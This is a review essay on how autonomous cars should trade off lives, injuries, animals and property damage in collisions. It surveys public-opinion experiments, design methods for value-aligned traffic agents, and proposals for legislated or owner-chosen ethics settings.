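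Simulation is a better way to study such choices, because researchers can repeat a situation and change one detail at a time. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts that other road users started, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger. A regulator could use the same method to simulate a child, a fence and a utility pole in front of the car at different speeds, and record what the car hits and how the damage scores change.

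## What surveys and experiments show about the public's ranking

Many researchers have asked the public what an autonomous vehicle should hit when it can't avoid a collision. In most of their studies people choose between one life and another, so the results are more informative about saving lives than about avoiding injuries or property damage. People seem to put humans above animals and animals above objects, but there is little evidence on whether they would keep to that order if preventing a bruise meant a huge property loss.

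### Lives against lives

In the best-known study, the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues collected millions of decisions through a website and published the results in 2018. Visitors decided whether a self-driving car should continue or swerve, knowing who would die in each case. The characters differed in age, sex, fitness and social status, and some were animals. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the strongest preferences across cultures were to spare humans rather than animals, more lives rather than fewer, and the young. The preference for humans over animals is consistent with the German Ethics Commission's code, but the preference for the young conflicts with its ban on distinctions based on personal features. Since every character either lived or died, the study couldn't show whether people rank death above injury, or injury above property damage.

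*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* in 2016, reports six online surveys of US residents about sacrificing a car's own passengers to save others. Of the 182 people in the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians, and only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian. A rule to minimise deaths doesn't settle that case, because one person dies either way.

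People were less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. In the third of Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, 259 people rated how likely they would be to buy different cars, on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to minimise deaths. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. The researchers concluded that such a requirement might lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. The surveys are weak evidence for this, because nobody could buy a driverless car in 2015, and the researchers themselves warned that opinions might change. They also didn't ask about property. Buyers who wouldn't give up their lives to save others might still accept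 damage to their car to spare someone an injury.

People favour passengers less when deciding what a car should do than when deciding which car to buy. In *Customer Preferences and Implicit Tradeoffs in Accident Scenarios for Self-Driving Vehicle Algorithms*, Pugnetti and Schläpfer (2018) gave 107 people, mostly young Swiss adults, 16 choices between killing pedestrians and killing the people in the car. The passengers were the respondent and, in most scenarios, family members. Respondents valued passengers and pedestrians about equally, although Pugnetti and Schläpfer had expected them to favour their own families.

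*Should it stay, or swerve?*, by Habla, Kataria and colleagues, reports the same result from a representative Swedish survey of 1,317 people, who made 12,815 decisions. The average respondent valued an additional passenger and an additional pedestrian equally if neither group was to blame. Respondents gave passengers more weight if the pedestrians had broken a social norm, and less if the pedestrians were children. These two preferences conflict in the street scene, because a child who runs into the road has also broken a norm.

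### Choices under risk

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked about uncertain outcomes instead. In their scenario, a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of a car, which can brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or swerve while braking and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%, and the chance of hitting the bystander was 50% or unknown.

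The first experiment had 872 participants. More than 85% of those who knew the bystander's risk preferred to stay in the lane, as did about 70% of those who didn't, according to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), an announcement by the Society for Risk Analysis. Preferences varied considerably with the stated risks, and nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. But people considered braking in the lane a reasonable default even when it didn't minimise the expected loss. For example, if the pedestrian's risk was 80% and the bystander's was 50%, staying in the lane would cause 30 more collisions per 100 cases than swerving.

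In the second experiment, 766 people judged a car's behaviour after the event. If the car had stayed in its lane, their view of what it should have done didn't depend on whether it had hit somebody. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when nobody was hit, but fewer than 20% did after a collision. A manufacturer that worries about its reputation therefore has a reason to keep its cars in their lanes, even where swerving would be safer.

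It is hard to tell whether these participants cared about the lane or about the bystander, who was in no danger until the car swerved. They might have chosen differently if the car had swerved towards a fence. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, found that people were willing to let a car swerve onto a pavement if this saved more lives, so the default of staying in the lane seems to hold only when less is at stake. If Davnall is right that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, that default is also the safer choice on real roads, whatever probabilities a survey gives.

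In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) report four experiments that replaced certain death with a chance of serious injury or death. Participants programmed their own car to hit either a tunnel wall, which endangered them, or five pedestrians. In the first experiment, 94 people made this choice at five levels of risk between 10% and 90%, with the same risk for the driver and the pedestrians. Hitting the wall would injure fewer people on average at every level, yet participants became less willing to do it as the risk rose.

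In the third experiment, 111 people could set the risk to the pedestrians above which the car should hit the wall instead. The average threshold rose with the risk to the driver but always stayed below it, so people accepted more danger for themselves than they would impose on the pedestrians. De Melo and colleagues conclude that people weigh the relative risks and don't follow a simple rule such as always saving the pedestrians. This is evidence against a strict rule about whom to protect, but not against putting people above property. It also doesn't show how people compare deaths with injuries, because the stated risk combined the two.

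In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked about ordinary driving instead of emergencies. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car between two other vehicles and let them move the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving it closer to one vehicle made a collision with that vehicle more likely, and any collision would kill everybody involved. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision.

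On average, people moved the car away from the middle, towards the vehicle with fewer occupants. Krügel and Uhl estimated that people would position an empty self-driving car about nine steps closer to a lone driver if the vehicle on the other side held five people instead of one. Participants did much the same when they imagined riding in the self-driving car, so they accepted a higher risk of dying to protect a larger group. They also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car driver, although a crash would have killed either.

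People may well be more generous with a tiny risk than with certain death, as Krügel and Uhl suggest, but participants took no risk themselves when they moved a car on a screen. The sample is also less representative than it looks, because Krügel and Uhl excluded everyone except the 1,807 people, of the 4,104 who began the survey, who answered both control questions correctly. The results therefore describe Germans who understood the task, and they may differ from Germans in general.

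### Objects, animals and people

Most studies don't include the option of damaging property. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, note that the scenarios are very often a matter of life or death, although such situations are rare on real roads. More recent work, such as *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, still poses a choice between a pedestrian and a driver.

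Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues came closer to testing the whole ranking in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017). They put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road, with a different obstacle in each of two lanes, and had them choose which one to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Each person made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

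When participants had four seconds to decide, their choices followed a clear order. They were most concerned to spare groups of people, then single people, then animals, then objects. This order matches the one in the German Commission's notes. A statistical model that gave each of the four categories a single value predicted 91% of the choices. Giving separate values to individual obstacles, such as a boy and a man, didn't improve the predictions.

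This is good evidence that people endorse the order, though most of the participants were students or visitors to a philosophy conference. They were also driving the car themselves rather than judging an autonomous one, and they couldn't brake.

The experiment can't show whether people apply the order strictly, because each choice set one obstacle against another. Both a strict ranking and a weighted sum that values people highly would put a person before an object. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to hold the injury constant and raise the value of the property. The table shows how such a test might work, with a bruise valued at €20,000 in the weighted sum.

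| The car must cause | Strict ranking | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A bruise or €1,000 of damage | Damage the property | Damage the property |
| A bruise or €50,000 of damage | Damage the property | Cause the bruise |
| A bruise or €200 million of damage | Damage the property | Cause the bruise |

Most people would probably abandon the strict order somewhere before the last row, as German criminal lawyers do when they accept a slight injury to prevent an enormous loss. Researchers could then repeat the test with a broken leg, and with small probabilities of each injury, to measure how much property damage people would accept to avoid each one. Engineers who use a weighted sum need those numbers, which they can't get from the Moral Machine.

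### Asking which considerations should count

Gros and colleagues first asked people what a car should take into account at all. They planned to combine considerations such as physical harm and arrival time in a weighted sum. They drew up a first list of considerations from medical ethics, where doctors also have to weigh harm, cost and fairness. They then recruited 100 people aged 18 to 34 on a campus and gave them pairs of traffic scenes, one a matter of life or death and the other ordinary driving. Participants rated the relevance of each consideration from 1 to 5 and could add any that were missing. These are some of the average ratings:

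| Consideration | Life-or-death scenes | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Whether the car acts legally | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

In life-or-death scenes, physical harm scored far above damage to the car, but in ordinary driving the two were almost equal. Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may therefore have to change with the situation, and that a car should not rely on a fixed hierarchy.

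Property damage can become more relevant without any change in its weight. Suppose a car values an injury at €150,000 and a dent at €3,000. If a manoeuvre has a 10% chance of injuring somebody, the injury adds €15,000 to its expected cost, five times as much as the dent. If the chance is 0.1%, the injury adds only €150, so the dent matters far more. A strict ranking could produce the same pattern, since property decides the choice when all the options are equally safe for people. The ratings are therefore compatible with both fixed weights and a strict ranking.

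The first list also left out damage to other people's property, such as a fence, although it included the cost of repairing the car. About half the participants thought the list was incomplete, and they most often wanted to add the car's surroundings and the consequences of a crash there. In response, Gros and colleagues added "environmental harm", which covers property, animals and nature, and gave the example of a destroyed statue. Because this category combines animals with property, they would have to split it before a car could rank a dog above a parked car.

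Gros and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of young people on one campus can't settle which values should guide a car. They describe the study as a test of their method and leave the choice of considerations to legislators.

### From opinion to rule

Sütfeld and colleagues argue that people's moral judgments depend heavily on context, so a car's rules for a collision should follow what people decide in similar collisions. Keeling (2017), in a commentary on their paper, replies that what people do doesn't establish what a car ought to do. He adds that drivers in an emergency can't think clearly, whereas programmers can.

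The virtual-reality results support Keeling's point about pressure. When one lane was empty, participants still hit the obstacle in 2.8% of cases with four seconds to decide and in 12% with one second. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that algorithms may be preferable to human decisions under such pressure. This objection is weaker for surveys, which give people time to reflect. Keeling's other objection applies to every study of this kind, because even a carefully considered majority view can be wrong.

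People also might not do what they say they would do. Sütfeld and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 10% of people who read about a runaway trolley chose to push a stranger off a bridge to stop it and save five others, compared with up to 70% in virtual reality. Choices about cars seem less affected by the format. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared written and virtual-reality versions of traffic dilemmas and found only minor differences. That makes written surveys more credible, although virtual reality doesn't involve real injuries or repair costs either.

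The way researchers ask the question can affect the answers. Only 23% of Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian. Yet *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* cites experiments by Frank and colleagues in which most people would sacrifice the passenger for the pedestrian, even when they imagined being the passenger. Social status was the fifth most important factor in the Moral Machine but came last in Gros and colleagues' study. Gros and colleagues suggest that a choice between only two outcomes may lead people to pick a "least worse" option that doesn't reflect their real views, though their student sample could also explain the difference.

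People's choices can also depend on what they believe others chose. In de Melo and colleagues' fourth experiment, 200 people learned how earlier participants had supposedly chosen. Those who read that 55% to 85% had hit the wall were more likely to do so themselves than those who read that 5% to 35% had. A widely reported survey could therefore change public opinion.

Preferences also differ between countries, and some would make bad rules. According to the security company Sophos, Moral Machine participants in countries with less economic equality favoured sparing the well-off. A car programmed to follow local opinion there would expose poor pedestrians to more danger, and majority support would not justify that.

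Those who want to use public opinion reply that a rule needs the public's acceptance to work. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* argues that ordinary people's views matter because they are the ones who have to accept the technology. Himmelreich also holds that a successful answer must have broad societal acceptance, and *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* agrees but argues that moral principles could win that acceptance. Pugnetti and Schläpfer recount that a Mercedes-Benz representative said the company's cars would always put the driver and passengers first, and that the company retracted this after a public outcry.

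Krügel and Uhl suggest that a driving algorithm trained on a representative sample's judgments could express a kind of consensus. But averaging people's judgments doesn't show that they agree. If half the participants want the car nine steps to the left and the other half want it nine steps to the right, the average is the middle, which nobody chose. The lone driver might also object to the car moving closer to them, no matter how many people voted for it.

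Bergmann and colleagues set a better standard, requiring a car's behaviour to be both morally justified and socially acceptable. Public opinion can therefore rule out a policy, but it can't justify an unfair one. Hitting a fence to spare a person easily meets both requirements. Sparing the rich rather than the poor would fail the moral requirement even if most people supported it.

*Goodness behind a wheel* describes a "hybrid" approach that combines lay intuitions with expert judgment. To rank the three values this way, lawyers and ethicists could first exclude distinctions such as age and wealth, and engineers could exclude manoeuvres a car can't perform safely. The public could then help decide questions that expertise alone doesn't settle, such as how much property damage is worth accepting to prevent a bruise.

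## Public values above the owner's wishes: the design method of Rakow and colleagues

Surveys can inform a ranking, but someone has to enact it and decide how much say a car's owner gets. In *Brake or Drive*, Rakow and Schwammberger propose that several parties specify their values, with legislation taking priority. After a public debate, legislators would set the top three values: saving lives, avoiding injuries and avoiding damage. A manufacturer's values would have a much lower priority, and an owner could add personal ones, such as saving fuel or arriving sooner.

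Rakow and Schwammberger later turned the idea into a design method with three colleagues. Their paper, *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025), describes how developers can find out in advance where a car's values will conflict and which of those conflicts the car may resolve on its own.

### Rules for the top values, learning for the rest

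Traffic law already settles some conflicts. A police officer's instruction overrides a traffic rule, and in the UK Highway Code a "must" rule overrides a "should" rule. But the code doesn't determine which of two conflicting "should" rules a driver should follow. Rakow and Schwammberger want cars to use moral values to resolve such conflicts.

Rakow and colleagues want people to write the top values into the software as explicit rules, because those values should come from public debate. A legislature can debate and amend the sentence "hit a fence rather than a person", but not the millions of numbers inside a neural network. They think a car could learn low-priority values, such as how much extra time its owner will accept to save fuel, from examples. Owners make that trade-off on every trip, so there are plenty of examples, and a mistake wastes only a little fuel or a few minutes.

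In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) give three further reasons why a car shouldn't learn its top values. Crashes are too rare for any set of training examples to cover them all. A car that copies good behaviour doesn't learn the principle behind it, so it may go wrong in a new situation. It also can't justify its actions to a court. The last two reasons are weaker than in 2021, because AI models can now generate principles and reasons for their behaviour, although these may not be what caused it. The rarity of crashes is still a problem. Legitimacy is too, because voters wouldn't have approved the values a car learned from its manufacturer's data, even if those values were excellent.

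If the ranking is strict, though, an owner's wishes will hardly ever count. A 100 km motorway trip takes 46 minutes at 130 km/h and 55 minutes at 110 km/h. The slower trip is probably a little safer, so a strict ranking requires it whatever the owner prefers, and the same reasoning may then require 100 km/h. Legislators would therefore have to set an acceptable level of risk as well as a ranking, and let owners choose below that level. Rakow and Schwammberger leave formally combining several parties' values to future work.

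One of their examples is also stricter than the ranking. A car taking a badly injured person to hospital is stuck behind a very slow vehicle and can't overtake because of dense oncoming traffic. Rakow and Schwammberger suggest that the car could mount an empty pavement if this can save a life and causes neither injury nor damage. Under the ranking, the car could also knock over a litter bin on the way, since saving a life outranks avoiding property damage. Perhaps they ruled out damage only to keep the example uncontroversial. But if an engineer made their condition a rule, the car would have to stay behind the slow vehicle to avoid damaging the bin.

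### Conflicts of goals, beliefs and actions

In the 2025 method, developers first express each value as a goal with a priority. They then turn the goals into rules and constraints on what the planner may choose. Consideration for cyclists, for example, might become the goal of not making them uncomfortable, and then a rule against overtaking them closely.

Rakow and colleagues look for clashing goals using a game-theoretic model that Rakow had helped develop earlier. It describes each road user by its goals, its beliefs about the situation and the actions open to it. A road user is in conflict if, given its beliefs, no course of action clearly meets its goals better than the others. For instance, two cars that reach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, each with the goals of driving on and not colliding, have to agree on who gives way. The conflict is only a believed one if a solution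 exists that suits both cars but one of them doesn't know about it, for example because it doesn't know that the other is about to turn off.

A value conflict is a situation in which every option compromises some relevant value. Deadly dilemmas are one example. Another is a truck that has a delivery to make but could slow down to let another truck pass. Rakow and colleagues model a value conflict as a conflict between the car and an imaginary second agent, whose goals are the car's moral and social obligations. The second agent has no power to stop the car, so the car can always ignore it.

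Suppose a prototype car has the goals of saving time and not making cyclists uncomfortable, but can't detect discomfort. It overtakes cyclists closely but legally, and its software never registers a conflict between the two goals. Developers can remove the conflict by enabling the car to recognise a nervous cyclist (changing its beliefs), disabling close overtaking (changing its actions), or giving saving time a lower priority near cyclists (changing its goals).

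Developers won't think of everything that bothers a cyclist, so Rakow and colleagues propose starting with cautious guesses and modeling typical encounters. A program then searches the model for situations in which goals clash. The developers show these to the people affected, for example as animations, and revise the model after hearing their reactions. Cyclists might explain that splashing and noise bother them as much as distance does. If a cyclist complains after the car is in service, developers can use its logs to explain the problem only if the logs include such details.

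In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) also turn values into goals and then into requirements that a program can check for conflicts. They applied their method to a network of medical body sensors. This suggests such checks are feasible, though traffic involves many more parties whose behaviour developers can't control.

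### What a car may decide alone

An autonomous car's operational design domain usually covers roads, weather and speeds. Rakow and colleagues add a value-aligned operational design domain, which specifies the value choices the car may make on its own.

The first part, the scope, lists the goals that the car may sacrifice and their relative importance. This ranking can be partial, as in a rulebook. The second part is a set of conditions. Entry conditions must hold before the car starts making these choices, and invariants must hold while it makes them. Exit conditions end the car's authority and determine who takes over. Each condition has a level of confidence that the car must reach.

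Rakow and colleagues give an example for a motorway:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Reducing emissions, minimising travel time and supporting smooth traffic, with no order between them |
| Entry condition | The car doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds |
| Invariants | The car is on the motorway in normal traffic, doesn't plan to leave within 30 seconds, and has the same destination |
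| Exit: ask the driver | The car is 85% confident that the trip will exceed the driver's limit of 20% extra time |
| Exit: hand over control | The car is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds |

On a trip that should take 60 minutes, the driver has accepted up to 72. The car can slow down without asking, to save fuel or let a truck merge. If it is 80% confident that the trip will exceed 72 minutes, it carries on, but at 85% it asks the driver. It needs less confidence than this to hand over control, which seems right because a needless handover is a nuisance, while a driver who isn't ready when the car leaves the motorway is a danger.

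All the goals in this scope are low-priority values. Saving lives, avoiding injuries and avoiding property damage aren't among them, so the car has no authority to sacrifice them for fuel or time. This is a clear way to keep the owner's wishes below the public values, and an inspector could check it by reading the list of goals. But if the car has to choose between hitting a person and hitting a fence, the conflict is outside this scope. The car must then switch to another domain that covers the choice, or defer to an outside authority such as the driver or a remote operator.

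### The dog, the barrier and the oncoming car

In *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025), the researchers introduce their method to a wider audience with a harder case. A dog runs into a quiet suburban road in front of an autonomous car. The car brakes hard but must also decide where to steer. It can swerve into the oncoming lane, where another autonomous car might make room; steer to the right and hit a roadside barrier; or continue straight and injure the dog. According to the post, the first two options would "risk only material damage".

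If that were true, the car should spare the dog, because the German Ethics Commission's notes rank higher animals above simple property damage. The oncoming lane might even be the best option, since nothing gets damaged if the other car makes room.

But both ways of sparing the dog can injure people. If two cars of equal weight collide head-on at 30 km/h each, each car's speed changes by 30 km/h, slightly more than Evans and colleagues' threshold for a severe risk to the occupants. Hitting a rigid barrier head-on at 30 km/h is about as severe, though scraping along it at a shallow angle is much milder. In the post's drawing, a car that leaves the road may hit trees. Reed and colleagues describe a British consultation on whether automated cars may mount the kerb, in which respondents warned that a car doing so at speed might burst a tyre, lose control or hit a lamp post and injure its occupants.

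The table gives invented figures for the dog case:

| Option | Chance of injuring a person | Chance of hitting the dog | Expected property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming lane | 10% | 0% | €4,000 |
| Barrier | 2% | 0% | €3,000 |
| Straight on | 0.1% | 90% | €500 |

A strict ranking of people above animals and property now requires the car to hit the dog, and the oncoming lane has become the worst option. If the car has slowed enough that the barrier is no more dangerous to its passengers than driving straight on, it should hit the barrier. The choice depends mostly on speed and angle, which the post doesn't give.

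The conflict model is more helpful with the oncoming lane, because it treats "the other car will make room" as a belief that might be wrong. If the cars can exchange messages, the other car can confirm that it is moving over. They would have to do this quickly, because two cars 60 metres apart, each travelling at 50 km/h, meet in just over two seconds.

### When there is nobody to ask

According to AIhub, a car can defer some decisions to its passenger or to a fleet management system. This works for choosing between arriving on time and saving fuel on the way to a meeting, because the car can wait a minute for the answer. It can't work in the case of the dog because, as Goodall argued, few emergencies last long enough for a person to take over. Rakow and Schwammberger had already accepted this in 2023, and thought that a car without moral guidance would most likely behave badly in such emergencies.

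Rakow and colleagues offer a partial solution. When the car hands over a conflict, it estimates the latest moment at which an answer would still help and prepares a fallback manoeuvre to limit the harm. If no answer comes in time, it carries out the fallback. In the dog case, that moment passes before anybody could answer, so the fallback determines what the car does. If the developers chose braking in the lane as the fallback, the car hits the dog.

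The ranking of the three values matters most in this fallback manoeuvre, but Rakow and colleagues specify only that the manoeuvre should mitigate harm. They don't say whether it should avoid a 2% risk to a passenger or a 90% risk to a dog. Legislators who wanted their values to apply in a crash would have to set rules for the fallback.

Rakow and colleagues also leave open when a car has failed morally. Ignoring a value once isn't enough to count as failure, since every value conflict compromises something. They suggest that developers could define how often a value must prevail, for example by requiring the car to put the environment before efficiency for more than half of the distance it drives. This works for emissions because they add up over a trip. For the top values, such as saving lives, a regulator needs a standard for each decision, since nobody would accept a car that put people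 before property in just over half of its crashes.

To judge a single decision, investigators also need a record of how the software assessed the situation. In Rakow and colleagues' method, the car explains its choice by recording its goal, the situation it perceived and what it tried to do. For the Waymo that hit a pole in Phoenix, such a record might have shown that the car was trying to pull over and that its software rated the pole as nearly harmless. Investigators could then have seen at once that the fault was in the car's perception rather than its priorities.

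Rakow and colleagues report no road test, and they fairly describe their work as a vision in the title of the refereed short version, *On the Vision of Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents Through Conflict Sensitivity* (2026). Developers could already use the search for conflicts, since it needs only a model and people to consult. The handover is much further from use, because a car would have to recognise a value conflict, explain it to somebody and receive an answer while driving.

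### Goal functions set by legislators

Reed and colleagues would give legislators a larger role than Rakow and colleagues do. They propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of what society considers good and bad behaviour that a car can use to calculate the best option. An international body would design the framework, and each country would set the values in it after public consultation and tests in simulation. Cars would switch functions at the border. Owners couldn't modify the function, but brands could still offer sporty or comfortable driving within its limits.

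Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone could restrict a goal function to emergencies, because nobody can describe unexpected situations in advance. A value-aligned operational design domain has the same difficulty, since it relies on the car to recognise conditions such as "normal traffic". A goal function that runs all the time avoids this problem and still gives an answer when the car has only two seconds left. But unless its designers build in a ranking, it needs exchange rates, like any weighted sum.

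Reed and colleagues didn't explain in 2021 how a community's preferences would get into the function. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, made a first attempt with an online survey in Britain about a self-driving bus. They analysed 1,502 responses, in which people rated their agreement with statements from 0 to 10:

| The bus should... | Average |
|---|---|
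| not break road rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| break road rules to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if passengers risk injury | 6.96 |
| protect its passengers first in an unavoidable collision with another vehicle | 5.23 |
| take more risks to make up for a delay | 3.39 |

Most survey respondents put safety above saving time, which supports Rakow and Schwammberger's division between public values and personal wishes. They agreed much less about whose safety comes first. When asked about protecting passengers, 25% chose the middle of the scale, which was the most common answer. The researchers also held two workshops, where the 15 participants strongly suggested that self-driving vehicles must always obey the rules, whereas the survey respondents had preferred breaking a rule to causing a collision. A public debate may therefore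 produce firm limits, such as taking no risks to save time, but not a complete ranking. Most respondents came through Facebook. The survey also used "cost" to mean the cost of providing the service, so legislators would still have to ask about damage to fences and parked cars.

The British government is now setting public values for real vehicles. Its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. Vehicles should minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, without disproportionately increasing it for any group, and should minimise potential harm when a risk occurs. The draft doesn't rank the principles or mention property damage. It also leaves other rules to cover handovers to a human driver.

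Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues did public research for the government on the standard behind the draft, a "careful and competent" human driver. Workshop participants found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and described such a driver more by behaviour than by outcomes. If that is typical, people may find it easier to tell a legislator how a car should drive than how much property damage should outweigh a minor injury.

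### Letting owners choose the ethics

Some researchers would let owners influence the top values too. In 2017, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that lets an occupant choose whether the car favours people outside, treats everybody equally or favours its passengers. Different insurance rules would apply to each setting. Reed and colleagues oppose the knob because the setting that favours passengers could kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived. The manufacturer would also still decide what each setting does.

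Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, keep the owner's choice but limit it by law. The owner picks one of six settings on the car's screen, each of which ranks the same eight concerns. The utilitarian setting gives top priority to harming as few people as possible, the altruistic setting to protecting people outside the car, and the egoistic setting to protecting its passengers. An owner can use the egoistic setting only when equal numbers of people are at risk inside and outside the car.

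All six settings put animals seventh and objects last, so no owner can rank property above people. Under all six, the car should also hit the barrier rather than the dog, unless hitting the barrier would hurt somebody.

Owners do choose whose life or health comes first, a choice Rakow and Schwammberger would leave to legislation. Their division is better because the egoistic setting puts strangers in more danger, whereas an owner who prefers saving fuel to saving time bears the delay. Millan Blanquel and colleagues reply that people disagree deeply about ethics, as they do about abortion, so the public might reject whatever experts decided. That is a good reason for countries to set different rules, but a weaker reason to let each owner decide how much risk a pedestrian must bear. Millan Blanquel and colleagues also cite researchers who favour a mandatory setting because most people would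 otherwise choose egoism, which would leave everyone worse off.

Legal limits would rule out some of the settings. The deontological setting protects children inside the car as strongly as people outside it, but gives adult passengers a lower priority. German law forbids weighting lives by age, so a car in Germany couldn't use this setting when lives were at stake.

The design also has a technical problem. Millan Blanquel and colleagues write that the car chooses the manoeuvre that complies with the most constraints, which can contradict the ranking. Suppose the owner has picked the altruistic setting, and the car must either hit a pedestrian or hit a wall and injure its only passenger just as badly. Hitting the pedestrian violates only the constraint against harming people outside the car, while hitting the wall violates two, against harming a passenger and against hitting an object. If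 the car counts violations, it hits the pedestrian, although the owner asked it to protect people outside first. Millan Blanquel and colleagues planned to simulate the settings next, which should expose the error quickly.
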